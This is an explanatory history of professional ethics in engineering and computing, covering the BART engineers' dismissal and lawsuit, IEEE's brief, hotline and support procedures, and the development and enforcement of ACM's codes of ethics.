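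Westinghouse's managers told Friedlander that the car had never gone through its acceptance test. The evening before the accident, its attendant reported to the control tower that it was running too fast, but nobody passed the report on, and the next morning the car went out as part of another train. Westinghouse used this account to argue that it was not responsible. BART's managers blamed Westinghouse, but they also said that the system had opened without enough time for trials or enough training for their staff.

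The accident confirms only some of the engineers' concerns, although Unger calls it decisive confirmation. Bruder had objected to the testing and the opening dates, and an untested car carrying passengers three weeks after opening day is the kind of failure he feared. But the engineers' reported complaints don't mention a crystal, and one bad component is little evidence of how often the whole system would fail.

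The state legislature's inquiry originated with Bruder's appeal to his professional society, not with the accident. Bruder was a licensed engineer and belonged to the California Society of Professional Engineers (CSPE). On 23 February, just before the board's public meeting, he telephoned the society's president, William Jones, and asked for support. Jones brought in the local branch, the Diablo Chapter, and in June the CSPE sent the state senate a report by Roy Anderson, a chapter member. The legislature's analyst, A. Alan Post, started from that report and in November published an inquiry that found several cases of mismanagement.

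The accident added urgency, and in December the senate commissioned a panel of three engineers, including Bernard Oliver, a former IEEE president who ran research at Hewlett-Packard. The panel found the train control below standard, and Oliver told a Westinghouse vice president that the design seemed not to have had the attention of the company's best people. Inspectors also examined what happened when circuits failed. Friedlander wrote in *Bigger bugs in Bart?* that a report by the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, had identified situations in which several simultaneous failures could stop the system detecting a train. Newspapers alleged that BART had been suppressing this analysis since 1971.

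BART made three changes to the trains and track equipment:

- It put a second crystal oscillator in every lead car, as a backup for the kind that had failed.
- It fitted cast-iron scrubbers to clean the wheels, because dirt insulated them and could keep the detection signal from crossing between the rails.
- It paid $1.3 million for a backup that remembered where trains were. Once the equipment had detected a train in a block, the block stayed locked until the equipment detected the same train further on, so a train could no longer vanish from the system while standing still.

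Hewlett-Packard, Oliver's own company, designed the third of these and gave BART a free licence to its patent. Westinghouse installed it but insisted it was unnecessary.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 87376* (1977) lists the steps the commission took in a safety case opened in February 1975. Its staff listed 67 safety items that needed correcting, and in September 1976 the commission ordered BART to deal with four of them urgently. BART now traces the redesign of its train control to the Fremont accident.

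IEEE had little to do with the inquiry or any repairs to BART. The senate had chosen Oliver for the panel as an expert. *Spectrum* ran five long articles on BART between September 1972 and April 1973, which informed other engineers but prompted no recorded repairs. IEEE filed its court brief in January 1975, two years after the panel had reported. While the engineers' lawsuit was still pending, an article in *IEEE Spectrum* (1974) predicted that the outcome would hardly affect the running of the trains. The three engineers did influence the trains without IEEE's help, because their complaints led, through the CSPE, to Post's inquiry.

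### The local chapter on trial

The CSPE did more for the engineers in 1972 than any other society, and it soon split over that help. Jones tried to reach Stokes after the dismissals but failed, and BART's top managers refused to meet the society. The CSPE considered going to court for the three engineers and took some first steps, but never followed through.

In November 1972 several CSPE officers, including Jones, who had asked the Diablo Chapter to look into the BART case, charged the chapter with unethical conduct for investigating it. They relied on a clause in the society's code of ethics against criticising other engineers. The same code required engineers to put the public welfare first, which the chapter's members had tried to do. A committee heard the charges and recommended rejecting them, and the CSPE's board agreed and commended the chapter for protecting the public.

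The society nevertheless dropped out of the affair at about the same time. Unger thought that members who worked for the consortium's firms had pressured the society. He cites no document as evidence, but his explanation fits the charges against the chapter. Anderson, who had written the report to the senate, wrote in *Ethical professionals without support* (1974) that, judging by what had happened to his chapter, engineering societies as then organised probably could not protect engineers who followed their codes.

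### CSIT takes up the case

*Social implications of technology* (Bogumil, 1981) traces CSIT to a petition by IEEE members. IEEE's Technical Activities Board set up the committee on 24 June 1972, more than three months after the dismissals. *SSIT Celebrates Five Decades* (IEEE SSIT, 2022) takes that date from the minutes. Also in 1972, over 82% of voting members, by Elden's figure, agreed to add professional activities to IEEE's constitution, which had until then limited the institute to technical ones. Without that vote, a brief about an engineer's employment would have been hard to justify under IEEE's own rules.

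Unger, one of the committee's founders, investigated the BART case by post. He interviewed none of the participants, and BART managers answered only one of his three letters, refusing to comment. He therefore had far more material from the engineers' side than from BART's. *The BART case*, published in the committee's newsletter in September 1973, concluded that the three engineers had acted as the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers required. The independent inquiries supported him on the state of the train control but did not look into the dismissals.

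On 25 March 1974 CSIT's members passed a resolution by 16 votes to none. IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute* reprints it. The members asked IEEE to set up ways of supporting engineers whose ethical conduct had put them at risk, such as mediation, formal investigations with published findings, litigation, and public condemnation of unfair employers. They also asked IEEE to intervene for the BART engineers at once, without waiting for those procedures, to set a precedent.

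IEEE's committee on ethics and employment practices reviewed Unger's file and backed the resolution. The board's executive committee appointed its own group, which included a lawyer, Frank Cummings, to consider the matter. The board then commissioned a brief, drafted by Frank and Jill Cummings, that addressed general principles and avoided taking the engineers' side on the facts. This meant IEEE didn't have to prove that BART's trains were unsafe or defend everything the three engineers had done, and it could avoid a direct quarrel with the companies involved.

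Also in 1974 IEEE adopted a new code of ethics that required members to protect the public's safety, health and welfare and to speak out against abuses that affected them.

### From a code of ethics to a contract

The engineers were suing BART for $885,000, alleging breach of contract and violation of their constitutional rights. Blankenzee also alleged that BART officials had discouraged other employers from hiring him. The constitutional claim had a chance because BART was a public body. In 1968 the US Supreme Court had ruled for a schoolteacher whose board had fired him for criticising it in a newspaper. Such a claim would not have helped an engineer at a private company, because the Constitution protects speech only against governments.

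The contract claim could have helped engineers everywhere, but it was harder to win. American courts generally allowed employers to dismiss employees without fixed-term contracts for any reason or none, a rule known as employment at will. George Geary, a salesman at US Steel, had warned his superiors that a type of steel pipe was dangerous. The company withdrew the pipe but fired him, and in 1974 Pennsylvania's highest court applied the rule and ruled against him.

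In the brief, which they filed on 9 January 1975, IEEE's lawyers asked the court for two rulings:

1. Evidence about professional ethics was relevant and admissible in the case.
2. An engineer has an obligation to protect public safety, and the law reads that obligation into every engineer's employment contract as an implied term. An employer who dismisses an engineer wholly or largely for acting on it breaks the contract.

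The first ruling would have let a jury see the codes, and the second would have given them legal force. A contract can include unwritten terms supplied by the law or the nature of the job. IEEE argued that an employer who hires an engineer hires someone with a duty to the public, and so cannot treat performing that duty as misconduct.

BART had never agreed to any society's code, so IEEE's lawyers asked the court to imply the term as a matter of law, whatever the employer had intended. The source of the duty therefore mattered a great deal, because if it came only from a code, a private society would be writing terms into other people's contracts. The new IEEE code also dated from two years after the dismissals. According to a later IEEE chronology, the drafters did not know that one of IEEE's predecessors had adopted broader canons of ethics in 1950, which would have shown that the duty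 already existed when BART hired the three engineers.

A second difficulty is that the rule could protect engineers who are wrong. As Unger describes the brief, an engineer who made a genuine effort to protect the public would not need to show that the danger was real. An employer could reply that it would then have to keep an employee who went to the press over every imagined fault. But if engineers had to prove the danger first, many could speak safely only after an accident. The lawyers also limited the rule to dismissals made wholly or largely because an engineer had tried to protect the public, so BART could have argued that it fired the three for lying to their managers.

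### The settlement

Soon after IEEE filed the brief, BART offered to settle, reportedly for $75,000, and the engineers accepted. That was about a twelfth of what they had asked for, or $25,000 each if split equally. Unger attributes their decision to lack of money, uncertainty about the trial and the false denials. No court ever ruled on IEEE's argument.

IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, which Elden edited, credits the brief with bringing about the settlement, but the only evidence is that the settlement came after the brief. A brief from the country's largest electrical engineering society may well have worried BART's lawyers, who would have found it awkward to tell a jury that the three engineers had behaved unprofessionally. But lawsuits often settle shortly before trial, and by then the state's inquiries had backed much of what the engineers said about the train control. The brief probably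 strengthened their position somewhat, though the size of the settlement suggests not by much.

The brief's effect on IEEE is easier to establish. IEEE had never before supported members in a dispute over ethics, and it wrote into its policies that its executive committee could file such briefs. The other half of CSIT's resolution led in 1978 to a Member Conduct Committee that could discipline or support members. That year CSIT gave the three engineers its first award for service in the public interest, with a certificate and $750 each. Yet almost thirty years after the settlement, IEEE had filed no other brief of this kind.

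The help came late for the engineers. They needed one to two years to get their careers back on track, and IEEE filed its brief nearly three years after BART fired them. The engineers said afterwards that they could not have justified doing anything else.

### What later courts decided

Unger writes that lawyers have used the brief's ideas in later cases, and he singles out a 1980 decision by New Jersey's highest court. Grace Pierce, a doctor at a drug company, had objected to testing a medicine with a high saccharin content on children. The court held that employees could sue, in tort or for breach of an implied contract term, over a dismissal that violated a clear mandate of public policy. It also held that a professional code could sometimes express such a policy. This was close to what IEEE had asked for, but Pierce lost because the judges decided that the Hippocratic oath did not clearly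 forbid the research.

California, where the BART engineers would have had their trial, took a different approach the same year, in the case of an oil company employee who said his employer had fired him for refusing to help fix prices. A later opinion published by Justia quotes the reasoning: the claim was based on a duty that the law places on all employers in order to carry out policies found in the state's criminal statutes, not on any express or implied promise in the contract. This type of claim is better for employees in that it can bring punitive damages, but worse for an engineer whose only support is a code of ethics, because the policy has to come from the law.

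Courts in other states disagreed about the legal weight of professional codes. Michigan's supreme court ruled in 1982 that the code of a private association of auditors did not establish public policy. New York's highest court came closest to IEEE's contract argument in 1992, when it found an implied term in the employment contract of a lawyer whose firm had dismissed him for insisting that it report a colleague's misconduct. But the legal profession's rules were backed by the courts and bound the firm as well as the lawyer, whereas BART had no such obligation to IEEE or the CSPE.

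In 1998, California's supreme court protected someone in a position like Bruder's. Richard Green, a quality inspector, had complained that his employer was shipping aircraft parts that failed inspection. He won the right to sue because federal aviation regulations covered the safety of those parts, not because of a code. BART's employees are now also protected by section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which covers people who report improper activity by the district's staff or contractors, according to the BART Office of the Inspector General's *Whistleblower Protection*. The legislature enacted that section in 1984, and Unger does not claim any credit for IEEE.

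## IEEE's help for dissenting engineers and its withdrawal

### One committee with two duties

IEEE's 1974 code told members to speak out against abuses that endangered the public, but nobody at the institute was responsible for enforcing it or for helping members who lost their jobs by obeying it. In 1977 members of IEEE's board of directors wanted a procedure only for punishing those who broke the code. The United States Activities Board, which looked after American members' professional interests, also wanted one for supporting engineers who followed it. The two boards compromised in 1978 on a Member Conduct Committee that would do both, according to a timeline in IEEE Spectrum that Elden, Unger and four other campaigners wrote forty years later. Elden and Unger, who have written most about the committee, also helped to design it. Elden wrote in *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE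 Ethics Advice* (2015) that he led the drafting of the support procedure and Unger led the drafting of the disciplinary one.

Under IEEE's bylaws of April 2021 (IEEE, 2022), anyone can file a complaint against a member. If the committee takes it up, the president appoints a hearing board, and the accused can answer the evidence before it. IEEE can censure, suspend or expel the member only if two-thirds of the hearing board find misconduct and two-thirds of the directors agree.

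Support has a procedure of its own. Elden, Larsen and colleagues (2017), in *Recommendations to the IEEE Ad Hoc Committee on Ethics Programs*, reprint the policy as it then stood:

1. The engineer sends a notarised statement naming the employer, the events and the clauses of the code involved, no more than two years after the incident.
2. The committee investigates, normally within 120 days. Before it contacts the employer, it gets a waiver from the engineer. It also assures the employer in writing that IEEE does not mean to bargain over pay or working conditions.
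3. If the committee finds merit in the request, it reports to the directors.

The directors then decide how much to do. The bylaws allow them to publish findings in the engineer's favour or to join a lawsuit, but only on issues of ethical principle. IEEE can't order an employer to do anything, so the effect of its support depends mostly on publicity and how much the employer dislikes it.

### Virginia Edgerton and the police computer

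Virginia Edgerton was an information scientist who worked for New York City on a system for tracking criminal prosecutions. In 1977 the city planned to run it on the computer that already helped dispatch police cars to emergency calls, and Edgerton thought the extra load could slow the dispatching. Her manager dismissed the warning. She then wrote directly to the officials overseeing the project, and the city fired her.

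In ETHW's *IEEE's Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV*, Elden recalls that Edgerton telephoned him that year to ask for help, and that he sent her to Unger because of Unger's work on the BART case. CSIT took up her case, and the new Member Conduct Committee recommended support, which the directors approved in 1979. This did Edgerton little practical good. The city never rehired her or admitted any problem with its emergency system, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Passionate Proponent of Professional Ethics for Engineers*, a 2021 profile of Elden. The Member Conduct Committee did not publicise its decision. CSIT did, but a committee of engineers was unlikely to embarrass a city government on its own.

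The support procedure then went almost unused for 18 years, and IEEE used the disciplinary one only once in that time, according to Unger's essay *The Assault on IEEE Ethics Support* (1999), the fullest account of what followed. Unger blamed a nearly complete lack of publicity, since most members did not know that the committee, or even the code, existed. IEEE's member newspaper, *The Institute*, first ran an article about the committee in February 1998, twenty years after the committee was founded. Ignorance may not be the whole explanation, because engineers who knew about the procedure could also see how little it had done for Edgerton. But requests for support started again when IEEE began to offer advice directly in the 1990s.

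An ethics committee of the United States Activities Board began the new effort by proposing a hotline for advice and a fund for engineers whom IEEE judged worth supporting. The directors studied the plan for two years, endorsed it in November 1994 and two months later voted to set up an Ethics Committee to carry it out. The new committee arranged for every IEEE member to receive the code once a year, started a regular ethics column in *The Institute* and wrote guidelines for engineers in disputes over ethics. Unger served on the committee from the start and chaired it in 1997 and 1998.

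### The hotline

The ethics hotline opened in August 1996 and worked mostly by email. IEEE staff answered routine questions and passed the rest to members of the Ethics Committee, who tried to reply within a few days. Questions from outside the United States usually went to a committee member from the sender's region.

Callers spoke with an experienced engineer, who could explain the code and suggest ways of raising a problem. Under rules they had agreed with IEEE's lawyers, the volunteers gave no legal advice, did not tell callers what to do and never spoke for IEEE.

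One or two calls came in each week, so perhaps 50 to 100 in the whole year. Some concerned publishing, such as reviewers who misused the papers they were reviewing. Unger also lists five serious cases:

- A company was basing its products on other firms' software without licences.
- Managers told an engineer to falsify tests on computer chip wafers in order to defraud the supplier.
- A group writing software for an intensive care monitor had fallen so far behind that it planned to cut back on testing.
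- An official fired an engineer who insisted on legally required emergency exit lights in a university building.
- A respirator for infants had a relief valve in the wrong place, which could expose them to dangerously high pressure in the lungs.

Sometimes the volunteers told callers that they had been treated badly but would struggle to prove it, and should probably drop the matter and look for another job. This may have been sound advice for the engineer, but it did not change the product. Unger writes that several suggestions led to satisfactory results, but he gives no details, so it is hard to tell whether any product became safer.

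In two of the five cases, the volunteers suggested applying for formal support. Both times, the Member Conduct Committee recommended granting it and IEEE's executive committee approved, for the first time since the Edgerton case.

One of the two was the respirator case. Salvador Castro had tried to get his employer to correct the defect, but the company refused and fired him. Elden brought the case to the Member Conduct Committee in 1998, and IEEE voted to support Castro in his lawsuit. (*Spectrum*'s profile of Elden gives the year as 1988, which must be an error because the hotline did not exist then.) Castro sued in Pennsylvania, whose highest court had ruled against George Geary of US Steel in 1974. According to the profile, the case was still in court in 2021.

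### The dispute over closing it

In July 1997 the staff director of IEEE's Insurance Committee told Unger by email that the committee was recommending that the hotline be closed because it was too risky. Unger protested and asked for a meeting, but got no answer. In August the executive committee ordered the hotline closed at once, without hearing the Ethics Committee.

A month later the executive committee appointed a task force to review the Ethics Committee's work. In February 1998 the task force praised that work and recommended reopening the hotline immediately. The treasurer objected, citing the Insurance Committee and IEEE's lawyers, and one vice president doubted that the bylaws allowed a hotline. Only the president of IEEE-USA, the institute's American arm, spoke in favour of the hotline. IEEE's president then made Unger leave the room while the lawyer gave his opinion, and the executive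 committee rejected the task force's advice. When Unger asked for a copy of the report, he was told, in effect, that it did not exist.

Officers gave legal liability as their main reason. Unger had asked other organisations about their experience. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, with about as many members as IEEE, answered over 7,000 ethics calls a year and had never been sued over them. The American Association of University Professors had advised professors about problems at work for decades, also without being sued. Two insurers had quoted the task force about $5,000 a year for one million dollars of cover.

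The accountants' record is less reassuring than it looks, because an accountant who calls a professional body often wants to know how a rule applies to their own work, whereas an engineer who reports a dangerous respirator is accusing an employer, the party most likely to sue. The professors' association is a closer comparison because its callers were also in disputes at work. The insurers' quote is better evidence than either, since the insurers would have had to pay the claims. The treasurer said the Insurance Committee had found the policies unsatisfactory but did not explain why, and the policies may have excluded the claims that worried IEEE most.

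Unger also said that IEEE carried no liability insurance for its standards work, although a dispute over a standard had cost the American Society of Mechanical Engineers $4.74 million in the Hydrolevel case. If that is right, IEEE accepted a larger risk for an activity it valued more, and fear of lawsuits can't fully explain the decision.

The proposed support fund, which members would have financed through voluntary contributions, met a different objection. IEEE has the tax status of a charity, and American law forbids charities to let insiders enrich themselves from their funds. IEEE's lawyer thought the tax authorities were unlikely to see the fund that way, but he advised asking them for a ruling first, at a cost of $5,000 to $10,000. The Ethics Committee agreed to wait. It then learned of a new concern, shared by the lawyer, that the request might lead the authorities to examine IEEE's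 other activities and find unrelated violations. The lawyer had no authority to work on the problem further, and the proposal did not advance. The professors' association, which had the same tax status, had run such a fund for over 40 years. According to Unger, the fund was probably lawful, and the obstacle was IEEE's reluctance to attract attention.

Some leaders opposed supporting dissenting engineers at all. Wally Read, IEEE's president in 1996, told the Member Conduct Committee in 1998 that the institute should stay out of ethical disputes between employees and employers. There is a reasonable case for his view. The constitution, as published in IEEE (2010), forbids the institute to bargain collectively over pay and working conditions, and most engineers who ask for support are in a dispute over a job. IEEE may also hear only one side, as Unger did when BART's managers refused to answer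 his questions. But the support procedure already addressed the constitutional problem by requiring a written assurance to the employer, so the constitution did not force IEEE to stay out of these disputes altogether.

Martha Sloan, IEEE's first woman president, chaired the committee that year and proposed a conflict resolution service as a middle course. It would have offered advice, independent experts and mediation, and worked with the ethics officers of large companies. Mediation might have helped earlier than the existing procedure did, since IEEE supported the engineers in the BART, Edgerton and Castro cases only after their employers had fired them. The proposal never reached the directors.

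Most of this history comes from people who lost the argument. The editor of the magazine that published Unger's essay invited other members to comment, and Elden later wrote in to support the essay. In 2017 the editors of *Spectrum* and *The Institute* told the campaigners that they knew of nothing published since 1998 that gave the board's reasons. In a memoir for ETHW, Elden blames managers with pro-business views in IEEE's leadership, but calls this his personal view. A lawyer's warning could have persuaded cautious officers, whoever employed them, but it does not explain why they rejected their own task force's advice after insurers had offered cover, or why they kept the report secret.

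### One sentence in a manual

IEEE later merged the Ethics Committee and the Member Conduct Committee into an Ethics and Member Conduct Committee (EMCC). A bylaw barred its members from advising individuals. In 2005 the board added the sentence "The EMCC shall not be involved in employee-employer disputes" to the committee's operations manual. Elden asked a senior staff manager whether this meant only union matters such as pay, and she replied that it also covered professional and ethical disputes.

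The restriction was in effect before anyone wrote it down. Charles Turner, who chaired the merged committee from 2000 to 2002, told Elden that a staff member screened requests for support before the committee saw them. No dispute between an engineer and an employer reached the committee in Turner's six years on it, but because of the screening, this does not show that engineers had stopped asking for support.

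Throughout this time, the bylaws and the support policy still offered help to engineers whose jobs were in danger. Elden learned of the restriction only in 2015, from Turner's slides. He wrote to IEEE's leaders, arguing that a sentence in a committee's manual could not override the bylaws. This is a good argument against the 2005 sentence but a much weaker one against the ban on advice, because that ban was itself in a bylaw.

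### What the directors decided in November 2017

Elden got no response until 2017, when IEEE's president, Karen Bartleson, passed his challenge to a temporary board committee on ethics programmes led by Greg Adamson. That committee was already considering whether to offer members training, advice on ethical questions and support with particular problems. Elden, Unger, Sloan, Turner and others formed a group to advise it. They asked the committee to delete both restrictions, separate the Ethics Committee from the disciplinary committee again and publish annual reports on cases. They also wanted a constitutional amendment, which a later board could not reverse without a vote of the members.

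In November 2017 the directors voted unanimously to revise the code of ethics. They reworded the duty to put the public first and added references to ethical design, sustainable development and intelligent systems. Elden says they restored ethics advice and support at the same meeting.

The bylaws give his claim some backing. The wording his group objected to in September 2017 barred the committee's members from advising individuals at all. By April 2021 it barred them only from giving advice about complaints, and allowed them to explain how to report misconduct. The provision for support in the 2021 bylaws had been there all along, so it is no sign of a restoration. The profile of Elden that *Spectrum* ran in 2021 mentions no new hotline and no engineer whom IEEE supported after Castro. Elden wanted IEEE to do more, and has since called for a separate society of engineers and technologists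 that business members would not control.

### What IEEE investigates now

IEEE's new process for reporting ethics violations took effect on 1 April 2021. The Institute's *IEEE Revises Reporting Process for Professional Ethics Violations* (2021) describes a single entry point, by telephone or web, that allows anonymous reports. IEEE also extended the time limit for reporting misconduct from two years to five and created a Conduct Review Committee to handle the reports.

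IEEE's ethics reporting process concerns behaviour within the institute. The *Ethics Reporting Line FAQ* (2021) listed harassment, plagiarism, bribery and misuse of IEEE's assets among the issues to report, and had no rule against reports about members' employers. IEEE has since added one. The current version limits reports to the institute's own business and tells members who want help with an employer to find their own lawyer or consult the employer. It lists about thirty categories of issue to report, most of which concern IEEE's own conferences, journals, finances, elections and staff.

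IEEE's *What to Know Before Submitting a Report* adds that IEEE does not review potential or future issues or examine matters involving outside organisations. These rules would have excluded much of what the BART engineers and Edgerton had to say. A warning that a train control system will fail, for example, is about the future and usually concerns an outside organisation. Membership alone does not give IEEE jurisdiction either, so IEEE also seems unable to use this channel to discipline a member who knowingly approves a dangerous design for an employer.

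An engineer could still try to request support separately under the 2021 bylaws, which send requests with allegations against employers to the Ethics and Member Conduct Committee. But the current guidance on the reporting line does not mention this option in its answer to members who need help with an employer.

IEEE's standards arm reminds people attending its meetings of the limits on who can be reported. IEEE SA's *Participant Behavior Individual Method* slides, approved in January 2026, state that anyone may report a member, or a non-member taking part in an IEEE activity.

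The directors can announce punishments to the membership. IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* reports a five-year suspension for a senior member with past and current university posts. The directors upheld a finding that he had violated section II.8 of the code, which forbids harassment. IEEE added a commitment against harassment to the code in 2020. One notice is a small sample, but it is consistent with the rest of the process. By enforcing a rule against harassment, IEEE can protect people in its own community without confronting a member's employer over a product.

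### SSIT's magazine and its award

SSIT, CSIT's successor, continued the debate over support. Its magazine, *IEEE Technology and Society*, published criticism of IEEE's leaders in Unger's essay and Elden's letter, even though IEEE owned it. The institute's main publications gave no reasons for the closures. The magazine did not bring back the hotline, but it left a record for later campaigners, who in 2017 gave the board's committee a list of articles for and against support. If the change to the bylaw on advice came from that campaign, it is probably the magazine's clearest effect on IEEE's rules. Connecting the magazine with any change by an employer is much harder.

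SSIT also gives the Carl Barus Award for Service in the Public Interest, which continues the prize that CSIT first gave to the BART engineers. IEEE's *Ethics and Ethical Support* records that Castro received it in Stamford, Connecticut, on 7 July 2001. Nearly four years earlier, IEEE had closed the hotline that had helped him. The award shows an engineer, and perhaps the next employer, that colleagues thought the dissent was right. It usually comes too late to save a job, and it doesn't pay for a lawyer. It also can't be much of an incentive to report a defect, because an engineer has to weigh the chance of a prize against the loss of a salary.

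Clinton Andrews, SSIT's president, took a more favourable view in a 2022 essay for the society. He credited it with recognising whistleblowers and persuading IEEE's leaders to take ethics and humanitarian technology more seriously. He also asked whether the social implications of technology had become "just another academic field", and whether SSIT should write policy briefs to influence governments. SSIT had brought in social scientists, lawyers and humanities scholars since its founding.

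In 2026 the society launched an annual Ethics Week. IEEE SSIT's *Announcing IEEE Ethics Week 2026* (2026) dates it 12 to 20 September and lists generative AI and integrity in scientific publishing among the reasons for holding it. IEEE's Innovation Committee paid for the event. IEEE can fund a week of discussion more easily than a hotline, because discussion rarely brings it into conflict with a particular employer.

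## ACM's codes of ethics and their enforcement

ACM's governing council adopted the society's first ethical text, the Guidelines for Professional Conduct in Information Processing, on 11 November 1966, more than half a century after the electrical engineers adopted theirs. Like the engineering codes of the time, the guidelines told members to have proper regard for the public's health, safety and welfare, and they added privacy to that list. ACM replaced the guidelines with a code in 1972 and adopted new codes in 1992 and 2018.

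### From disciplinary rules to principles

ACM's Code of Professional Conduct of 1972 had the same three layers as the code that American lawyers had adopted in 1969: broad canons, "ethical considerations" for members to aim at, and disciplinary rules that they had to obey. ACM could admonish, suspend or expel a member who broke a disciplinary rule.

*Codes of Ethics*, an appendix to a late-1990s computing textbook, summarises the upper two layers. Most of the five canons concern honesty, competence and responsibility for one's own work. Under the fifth, members were to "consider health, privacy, and general welfare of public" in their work. The most concrete passage is about personal data. Members were to collect as little as possible, limit who could see it, keep it secure, decide how long to keep it and dispose of it properly.

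*Using the New ACM Code of Ethics in Decision Making* (Anderson, Johnson and colleagues) explains that societies wrote codes of this kind because a code helped establish an occupation as a profession, and a code backed by a review board helped convince the public that the profession could regulate itself. The preamble to the ACM's 1972 code, which opens with "recognition of professional status by the public", fits this account. But a programmer expelled from the ACM could keep working, unlike a disbarred lawyer.

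ACM's 1992 code was largely a statement of aims, with 24 "imperatives" that each completed a sentence beginning "As an ACM member I will" (ACM, 1992). It described adherence as "largely a voluntary matter", although ACM could still end a person's membership for gross misconduct. The code's main purpose was to help members make decisions, and judging complaints had become secondary.

ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics later gave two reasons for the change in *Making a Positive Impact*, an article in the society's monthly magazine, *Communications of the ACM*. ACM had wanted to replace rules that required particular technologies, which might go out of date, and to educate members instead of monitoring them. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the 1972 canons and ethical considerations, which name no technology. The wish to educate explains much more of what changed.

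The second imperative of the 1992 code nevertheless "prohibits use of computing technology in ways that result in harm" to users, the public, employees or employers. Members had to report signs of danger in a system, and if their superiors did nothing, it might be necessary to "blow the whistle". Under the code, employees whose objections failed might still have a contractual or legal obligation to continue, but they were expected to follow their own ethical judgement and were responsible for the consequences either way. ACM did not promise to help anyone who refused.

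### The code of 2018

By 2016 the committee thought the 1992 code was out of date because computing had spread into cars, pacemakers, audits and war. A task force led by Don Gotterbarn, a specialist in computer ethics, published successive drafts for comment by members and non-members, and the council adopted the final version on 22 June 2018.

The new code covers more people than ACM can discipline. Its principles begin "A computing professional should", and the drafters meant them for anyone in computing, including students and managers. Only the last principle, which treats violations as inconsistent with membership, specifically addresses ACM members. When the drafters published their second draft in Communications of the ACM, they explained that they had replaced the word "imperatives" with "principles" to be less prescriptive.

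The 2018 code treats harm more realistically than the 1992 code. It defines harm as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust" (ACM, 2018), and accepts that some systems are meant to cause it. Their builders must ensure that the harm is ethically justified and minimise it. The task force had self-defence and just wars in mind. Read literally, the 1992 code would have barred members from working on any weapon.

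Two other passages bear on systems that affect the public:

- Leaders have an added responsibility for "systems that become integrated into the infrastructure of society". They should set fair rules for access and keep monitoring how society uses the system. Where no suitable standard of care exists, computing professionals have a duty to see that somebody develops one.
- Professionals should take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess it frequently as it evolves, "or it should not be deployed".

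The task force at first refused to write anything specific about artificial intelligence or security because it thought members could derive such duties from general principles. The final text has a sentence on machine learning and a principle on security, so the drafters evidently decided that general principles were not enough. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has since written its own code.

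Many commenters asked for definitions of "harm" and "public good" that would make it clear what the code required in a given case. The task force declined, arguing that social values change and that a competent professional should be able to reason about such terms. The booklet that ACM published with the code illustrates this reasoning with invented cases. In one, a web host protects criminals who spread malicious software, and a team of security companies and government bodies builds a worm to destroy their services. The worm does deliberate harm and breaks into computers without permission. The ethics committee concludes that it can be consistent with the code, provided the team has tried other means and limits the damage to innocent customers. Another professional could apply the same principles and decide that the risk to those customers was too great. Such disagreement is acceptable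 in a guide to judgement, but it makes it hard to find anyone in violation of the code for reaching the wrong answer.

### How ACM handles a complaint

While the code itself became less like a rulebook, ACM's procedures for enforcing it became more elaborate. ACM set them out in August 2022 as follows:

1. Someone sends in a form naming the member and the part of the code at issue, normally within 180 days of the event.
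2. The chair of the Committee on Professional Ethics decides whether the complaint is within scope and has enough substance to pursue.
3. The chair can offer the accused a way to settle the matter at once. Otherwise staff or committee members interview people and collect documents.
4. In consultation with ACM's chief executive, the chair decides whether the member broke the code and recommends a penalty.
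5. A member who rejects the penalty gets a hearing before ACM's council, or before a panel of three council members if the chair offers one. The council must find that the violation more likely than not took place, and three-quarters of all its members must agree.

Penalties range from a letter of admonishment, counselling or community service, through bans on attending conferences, volunteering or publishing with ACM, to suspension or expulsion.

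*Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* (Wolf, 2024) records that the committee finished updating ACM's enforcement policy in March 2024. Marty Wolf, a computer scientist, chaired the committee and led all its case subcommittees, which investigate and decide complaints. Appeals, which used to go to ACM's president, now go to a separate ACM Appeals Committee, whose decision is final. A sanctioned member has thirty days to appeal and must bring new material or another substantial reason for a different decision.

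Two provisions in the 2022 procedures would have made it difficult to pursue a member over a harmful product. The first let the chair and the chief executive decline any complaint, including on the grounds that another organisation had a more substantial interest in the matter or that a court or government was already looking into it. Most complaints about a system built for an employer would meet one of these tests. The second was a time limit, though the chair could choose to accept a late complaint. The limit was short compared with the time it takes for a system's effects to become known. Volkswagen began selling diesel cars with software that cheated American emissions tests around 2009, and regulators exposed it in 2015.

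The ban on retaliation is equally limited. ACM can punish a member who threatens someone for reporting a violation to ACM in good faith. It cannot punish a company that fires an engineer for making such a report, because companies are not members in the way individuals are.

### What ACM has punished

ACM runs three separate systems of complaints, and only one concerns the code of ethics. Wolf and four colleagues gave approximate yearly figures in Communications of the ACM (2023):

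| Policy | Complaints a year | Complaints ACM could pursue | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications, including plagiarism and peer review fraud | About 100 | About 35 | Publications Board |
| Harassment at ACM events | 10–15 | 5–10 | Committee on Professional Ethics |
| Code of ethics | 5–10 | 2–5 | Committee on Professional Ethics |

A table in the same article lists five to ten investigations a year under the code, probably by mistake, since the text gives that as the number of complaints. Even the higher figure is very small for a society with over 100,000 members.

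The publication cases are better documented. According to ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update*, the society received 376 complaints in the fiscal years 2017 to 2025. It had resolved 183 of them and found a violation in 115. It counted 58 complaints in 2022 and 36 in 2023, well below the yearly figure of about 100 that Wolf and his colleagues gave, and it does not explain the difference. Of the 82 complaints in 2025, 62 concerned authorship, including plagiarism, and 14 concerned peer review. In one case, ACM barred a conference organiser from all its venues for 25 years for a scheme that padded the reference lists of more than 100 papers with citations to the organisers' own work.

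None of the sanctions ACM has made public concerns the social effects of a system a member built. The best-known expulsion was for gross scientific misconduct and came out of a years-long investigation, which also exposed a ring of researchers who colluded in reviewing papers. ACM named only one person in the ring, sanctioned the others and in some cases told their employers.

ACM keeps most cases confidential, so it could have punished someone privately for a harmful system, but it probably has not. Wolf and his colleagues' example of a violation of the code was a conflict of interest at a conference that ACM did not run. The one real case they described concerned research fraud, and the one they invented as an illustration concerned harassment. Wolf's report for the following year mentions dozens of meetings about complaints but does not give the subjects of the complaints.

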